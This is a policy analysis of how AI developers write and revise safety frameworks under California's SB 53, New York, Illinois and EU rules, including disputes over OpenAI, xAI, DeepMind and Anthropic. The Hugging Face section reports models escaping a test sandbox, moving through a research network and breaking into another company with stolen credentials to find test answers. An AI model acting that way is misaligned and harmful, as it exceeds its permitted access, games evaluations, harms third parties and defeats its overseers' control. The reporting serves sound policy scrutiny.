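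OpenAI therefore treated two uncertainties differently. It assumed the model had a dangerous level of hacking skill because it couldn't rule that out. But it lacked a good test for autonomy, and concluded from weaker evidence that the model did not have enough autonomy to matter. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have needed the safeguards under its own reading.

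OpenAI did not claim to have equivalent protection. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a full report on internal safeguards. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the requirement applied.

OpenAI announced its reading in the document that accompanied the release. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and that it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions. The timing fits strategic loosening, because the narrower reading allowed OpenAI to release the model without further work. It fits an honest drafting error about as well, because a company may notice a badly worded rule only when it first has to apply it. Dated internal drafts from 2025, or earlier decisions that assumed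 one reading or the other, would be better evidence of what OpenAI had meant.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the legal risk by changing the sentence before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the allegation was especially embarrassing because the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their own choosing and be honest about it.

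The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second set of allegations avoids that problem. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. The governance framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of danger in each category except manipulation, for which it has not yet worked out tiers.

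In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. It told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

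Whether OpenAI promised to publish tiers is less clear than the allegation suggests. The company writes in its governance framework that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It never expressly promises to publish a tier for every model.

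For cyberattacks, the omission may have hidden little from the public. OpenAI's definition of Tier 3 matches its definition of a Critical rating in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI published a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, so a reader could work out the missing tier. The definitions for biological weapons match in the same way.

Loss of control is a more serious gap, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, as the Midas Project pointed out. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results, whether or not it used the word "tier". If it did not, it seems to have departed from its governance framework. OpenAI could answer that it published the substance under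 another heading, or that an estimate was not yet practicable. Forlini found no section in the system cards corresponding to any of the four categories.

OpenAI may have had a reason to avoid publishing a tier. A Tier 2 rating would mean admitting that a model could reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including by hiding its intentions from staff who read its reasoning. But the company might simply have failed to connect a document written by its lawyers with reports written by its safety teams.

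SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, but OpenAI included it in a document that also has to satisfy European rules. The law penalizes a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but does not specify whether this includes promises on subjects the law doesn't cover. If those promises count, a company takes on extra liability whenever it voluntarily adds a subject, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework short.

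### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of what happened:

1. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers.
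2. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Their only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software from public collections.
3. They found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
4. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials and other techniques.

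Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. The law defines four types of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
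- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but nobody has reported a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. According to the California Legislature analysis, the late amendments limited some types of incident to those that actually result in harm. Those amendments may have turned an escape that OpenAI had to report into one it could legally not report.

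The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth type, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED also reports that the exclusion expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and had not asked them to leave the sandbox. The state could therefore argue that the fourth type covers the intrusion. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not the same as deceiving anyone. It would have more trouble arguing that the episode showed no increase in catastrophic risk, since its models evaded its control and carried out a cyberattack without oversight, two of the dangers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

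Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion, it had to follow its framework when using models internally. OpenAI writes there that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in closed environments with limited outside connections. The models that attacked Hugging Face did run in such an environment. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise exactly as written, since it didn't promise that models would be unable to escape the sandbox.

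The intrusion also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put its safeguards against misalignment in place. Their concern was reasonable, because the February dispute was about protecting the company against its own models during internal use. But the policy required those safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which may not include a test, and nobody has shown that the safeguards would have stopped the models in July.

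OpenAI did make some burdensome changes afterward. Fortune (2026) reports that it paused some internal work on Astra, which had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, until it could add stronger security controls. The company said improving its testing and training had taken "substantial engineering work". This is some evidence against strategic loosening. Still, the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework called for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and a partial pause may have fallen short of that. The pause also came soon after a very public failure, which could explain it as well as any written policy or SB 53 could.

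### The attorney general's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents.

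The state makes several further allegations:

- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.
- Its agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases holding health information, and obtained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.
- OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
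- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

If the figure of 80 is right, it suggests that the state would learn little from SB 53's incident reports alone. A developer could lose control of its models dozens of times without having to report any of the incidents, as long as nobody got hurt and no model deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

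The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, but it does not appear in the complaint's caption or introduction. The caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. SB 53 could still support part of the case, because the unfair competition law also applies to business practices that violate other laws.

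The older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. In this suit, the state is also asking for a court order to make OpenAI remove the danger. To win on public nuisance, the state would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably endangered the public, but not that OpenAI broke any of its own rules.

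A developer that wrote only "we may use a sandbox" could therefore still be liable for running a dangerous test, as with negligence law in the Wal-Mart case. But if OpenAI loses on the claim about misleading statements because it described its testing as secure, other developers may describe theirs more vaguely.

OpenAI's internal records will probably matter more than the wording of its policies. In February, OpenAI wrote that advanced hacking skills could remove an obstacle to a model sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control, but that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to do either. To show that the July attack was foreseeable, the state would need evidence about the newer models, such as alerts that staff saw before the intrusion.

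The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment on the day of the suit, but its story, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), includes no reply. OpenAI had earlier written that the intrusion showed a need for better alignment, stronger protections during tests and closer monitoring, according to KQED. A spokesperson also said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Bonta has since written in a newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

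### Proposals to change the law

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, although that definition determines which escapes a company must report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it was strong but that he did not consider the work finished.

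One narrow amendment would require developers to report whenever a model enters another organization's computers without permission, even if it does no serious damage. Such an event is easy to describe, and the victim could often confirm it. The state would probably receive more reports of minor incidents, but it would no longer depend on a company's judgment of whether an intrusion was dangerous enough to report.

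Gallagher wants broader changes. She argues that the current laws set few minimum standards, assign no independent party to check compliance, and do not stop companies from weakening their commitments. An auditor would fix only the second problem, since a company can easily pass an audit of a vague framework. She points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the required outcomes and would license and supervise private bodies, which would compete to develop technical methods for achieving those outcomes.

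The main objection to prescribing standards is that nobody yet knows what they should be. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of prescribed content a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best safeguards. This is the usual case for management-based regulation, and it is a good argument against writing a particular test into law. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to report intrusions or get an outside check, because neither requirement would tell them how to build their models.

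Congress could make some of these questions moot. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that federal law override state AI laws but did not propose national requirements for safety frameworks. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, would instead apply much of SB 53's model nationally, including public frameworks, incident reports and reports on risks from internal use. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, so California could lose the power to penalize companies for violating their frameworks before a court has decided what counts as a violation.

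## How AI companies word and revise their safety frameworks

Other developers' frameworks, like OpenAI's, leave room for argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%.

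Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks when they like. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened several promises in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its best-known promise in February 2026.

### What the grades measure

The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They wrote 65 criteria, drawing on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. A framework scores higher for saying "we will" than for saying "we may consider".

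One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from a biological weapon. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining such limits. They tended to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

Low scores are unsurprising, because airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their methods. The gap between the median of 18% and the combined best of 54% is more informative, because it shows that most companies could promise more than they do. But 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

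The study's main limitation is that it grades what companies write rather than what they do. A careful company scores badly if its document is thin, and a company with detailed promises scores well even if it breaks them. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on them. The study also does not assess whether a promised process would work, so a company gets credit for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

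This focus on the frameworks affects the rankings. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, looked at more than the frameworks and gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

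### Clear about who decides, vague about what

Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that writes "we may consider pausing" complies with its framework even if it never considers a pause.

The frameworks are clearer about procedure. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. But executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders, for example, are responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". An outsider with the minutes could check that the right people met and read the right reports, but would have little basis for saying that the executives broke the policy by approving a dangerous model.

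Some of this vagueness is justified. Companies are more precise about protecting their models from theft than about preventing misuse, probably because they can borrow established methods from cybersecurity. They are weakest on preventing loss of control, where the median score was 6% and frameworks mostly describe research that the company hopes to do. Companies can't promise safeguards that don't exist yet, but scientific uncertainty is a weaker reason for being vague about whether they will contact the police.

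### Old and new wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. The researchers compared xAI's February and August 2025 versions, and DeepMind's versions 2.0 and 3.0, also from 2025.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to have outsiders test them | xAI "may also provide" outside testers with unredacted publications |
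| xAI: contacting law enforcement | A commitment to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| DeepMind: updating its argument that a model is safe | It "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| DeepMind: threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
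| DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

xAI worded many of its commitments with "would" in the February version of its framework, but used "may" throughout the August version. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores and found no clear justification for the changes.

DeepMind's removal of "2x" matters because the old text gave outsiders something to measure. If AI progress had doubled from its 2020–2024 pace, they could have asked why DeepMind had not declared the threshold crossed. Under the new text, DeepMind can choose both the historical period and the meaning of "substantially". The old figure was only an example, though. DeepMind has not given a reason for the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found the pace of progress too hard to measure, or whether it has kept the same councils and tests but publishes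 less about them.

The evidence of strategic loosening is stronger for xAI. Its February draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds. The final version of the document, published in August, no longer contained them. Gateway Learning had similarly broken its privacy promise before rewriting it. xAI can fairly reply that a draft isn't binding, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. But xAI still has good reason to explain why it dropped them so soon after Grok 4 exceeded them.

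### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company had to have in place at each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic would have had to pause even if its competitors did not.

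Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

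- The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favored growth and competitiveness over safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

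Anthropic based these changes on an argument about competition. If one careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

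Anthropic deserves some credit for openly giving up its promise to pause. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept the word "pause" and quietly weakened the conditions for it. Anthropic also now has to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it.

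Critics object that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the old promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself "to the mast". A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had invited him to hold the company to it.

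Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. Karnofsky is right about the text, but a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome gives the public little protection, even if the company made it sincerely.

### Learning or loosening?

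On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old rule, crossing it would have required the company to set out the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and show how it had reduced them. Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on sabotage risks anyway.

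Anthropic learned that its thresholds were hard to apply. Their ambiguity is a reason to write better ones, but does not by itself justify dropping the promise to pause. The argument for dropping it rests on the disadvantage of pausing while competitors continue. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Version 3.0 therefore looks like a mixture of learning and strategic loosening, though the company was unusually frank about both. Anthropic argues that the old rule would have set it back a great deal without making the world safer, which could be true if its competitors would not have slowed down.

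Smaller revisions raise the same question. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements for its next level of security, which it began applying the same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger it had in mind came from many people using one without safeguards. The timing of the second change is suspicious, but an outside expert can at least assess the argument for it.

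The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model reached it if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic narrowed the threshold again in July to exclude cases where AI tools greatly speed up progress but the overall pace is steady or slowing.

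For example, suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual pace as easy discoveries ran out, but AI tools brought it back to normal. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though the tools had doubled the pace. It argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants to detect runaway acceleration. That is reasonable, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

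Anthropic then announced in a November 10 stock market filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic kept redefining the threshold to avoid reaching it. But a day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, so an announcement about future models may not trigger one.

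As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text, version 3.4, as current. The company keeps old versions online, marks the changes in most of the recent ones, and explains them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the policy. Not all the changes favor the company. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

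### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies measure risk against what their competitors do. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Meta's most serious threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a dangerous rival might not reach it. Before version 3.0 of its own framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

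Such clauses have a sensible rationale. If anyone can already download a model that produces instructions for making a weapon, blocking the same answer in a second model protects few people and drives customers away from its developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Safety standards can slip one step at a time. Suppose every leading model blocks 95 of 100 dangerous requests. One company loosens its filter to please customers, and its model now blocks 90. A second company can then drop to 90 too and say it has added little to the existing risk. If a third drops to 85 and the others follow, each model answers 15 dangerous requests instead of 5, even though most of the companies only matched a competitor.

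Under its current clauses, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. In the second, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then do at least as well.

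These promises are better than permission to copy the least careful company, but they don't cover what may be the most dangerous situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either clause applies. For other cases, it now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing", so it could continue in every such case without breaking that promise.

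If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. These requirements would put the company's reasoning on record, but they do not prevent a decline in standards.

### A separate document for the law

Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It is the company's framework under the law and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, Anthropic writes that it will handle legal requirements that go further than the policy or differ from it "through separate documents". OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since May 2026.

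If SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow only the compliance document, the company can break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without violating that requirement. California could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, since it too describes how the company manages catastrophic risk, but no court has ruled on this. The bans on misleading statements in SB 53 and the FTC Act still apply, and investors can sue over false statements in a stock market filing.

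An AI company can aim higher in a document that does not expose it to fines, as a Massachusetts factory can in its pollution plan. It can also be more candid. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had missed a testing deadline. Its lawyers would have been much more wary of that admission if each missed deadline could bring a fine.

The public may give Anthropic credit for one document while the state enforces another. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its compliance framework because they considered the policy more comprehensive. Anthropic's leading score of 34% therefore applies to a voluntary document that the company has since rewritten. A fairer test of SB 53 would apply the same 65 criteria to the documents that companies have designated under the law.

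The dates give little support to the idea that legal liability caused the looser wording. xAI, DeepMind and Anthropic made their 2025 changes before California could fine anyone for breaking a framework. Lawyers can prepare for a law before it takes effect, and California legislators were already debating SB 53 when xAI published its August version, but neither xAI nor DeepMind explained its revision clearly enough to settle the matter. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after the law took effect, but by then it had a separate compliance document, and it complained of too little regulation.

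SB 53's clearest effect so far is on where companies put their promises. Researchers could test whether it also makes wording vaguer by comparing the large developers it requires to have a framework with smaller ones that publish one voluntarily. If the large developers switched from "will" to "may" more often than the smaller ones after 2025, and mainly in their compliance documents, liability would be a likely cause.

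### What the companies do

The best systematic evidence on companies' conduct concerns earlier promises, the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These covered subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point on a question only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to support a yes.

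The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

That last figure probably understates how well companies guard their models. They have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the 16 also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. The study gets closer to companies' conduct than a grade for wording does, but it measures only what they disclosed. It also cannot show whether they would have done the same things without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they did to meet each commitment, which would help outsiders judge whether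 it changed anything.

Some evidence suggests that companies act on their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Many frameworks call for this kind of precaution. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological content, which it put into use in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and fear of a scandal might have had the same effect. Still, Anthropic followed a specific rule when symbolic compliance would have cost less.

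Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management is still voluntary. They warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A company could therefore run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous capability.

Anthropic's roadmap includes a small example of a goal that outsiders can follow. The goal was to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as met in October 2026. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had published the goal, the deadline and the method of comparison in advance.

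In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

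Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which supports its claim that it would still hold back when it saw a need. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news. The decision may therefore have hurt the company less than a pause usually would.

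Amodei presented Anthropic's recent steps as a voluntary demonstration of the laws he wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Because Anthropic chose the length of the delay, it can also end the delay before its security is ready. Its next risk report, due by early 2027, would be a good place to show what the extra weeks achieved.

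## New York, Illinois and the European Union: outside limits on self-written AI rules

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to drop its promise to pause. California's SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its required framework without permission, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice that is stricter about what a framework must contain. All four jurisdictions let companies write their own safety rules, but they give outsiders different amounts of control over those rules.

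### New York's new regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act closely tracks SB 53, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, explains that from January 1, 2027, the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it.

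Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York can still punish repeated breaches more heavily than California, where the maximum stays at $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer promises an outside test before every release and skips it for three models. If a court counts three violations, the developer could owe up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford either amount.

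New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee AI developers. The office can write rules, although developers do not need its approval for their frameworks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 creates no dedicated regulator and no binding regulatory authority. If every developer used "may" throughout its framework, New York's office could try to fix the problem with a rule on how specific frameworks must be, whereas California would probably have to amend its law.

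### Illinois's outside auditors

Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits. The act takes effect in January 2027, but it does not require large developers to have a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

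Each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. According to Greenberg Traurig, auditors must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

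The auditor decides whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework. This improves on SB 53, under which the public mostly has to trust a company's own account of its compliance. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits check companies against their own standards. An auditor can ask for test records if a framework says "we will test every model before release", but has nothing to check if it says "we may consult outside experts".

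Audits could therefore give companies more reason to write vague rules, because they make broken promises more likely to be discovered. The word "substantially" weakens this incentive, since a company that misses one minor deadline may still pass, but it also lets the auditor excuse more serious breaches.

The developer also chooses its auditor, as Facebook chose PwC. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even with no other financial tie to the company. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal system to address this problem. The government would examine developers itself at first and accredit private verifiers. In the final phase, it would assign one verifier to each area of risk.

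Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers see a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The strictest state may set the audit standard for the rest, because a company that uses one framework everywhere will have that framework checked by an outsider wherever it operates.

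### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. These companies must assess and reduce the risks regardless of their own policies, so the act sets a legal minimum.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

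The safety and security chapter is more specific than the state laws about what a framework must contain. Every signatory must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable tiers of risk or justify using another test of what is acceptable. It must also describe the safeguards it will apply at each tier, and it may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Signatories must also describe how they intend a model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, GovAI, 2026) examines this requirement.

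The company still decides where to set the tiers, but the requirement that they be "measurable" limits how vague they can be. DeepMind's revised threshold for AI that speeds up AI research would be hard to defend as measurable because it has no number or comparison period.

Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and of every update, within five business days of adopting it. Each update needs a log explaining what changed and why. The office does not approve frameworks in advance, but the Commission can demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The code also calls for independent outside testing unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified tester. These testers look for dangers in the model, unlike Illinois auditors, who check whether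 a company has broken its own framework.

A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the act, while a company that has not signed must show this some other way. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. This gives signatories weak protection for following a policy, but a policy entirely of a company's own design would not qualify.

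The table compares the four regimes.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | Ten topics | Similar to California | Similar to California | Four named risks, with measurable tiers or a justified alternative |
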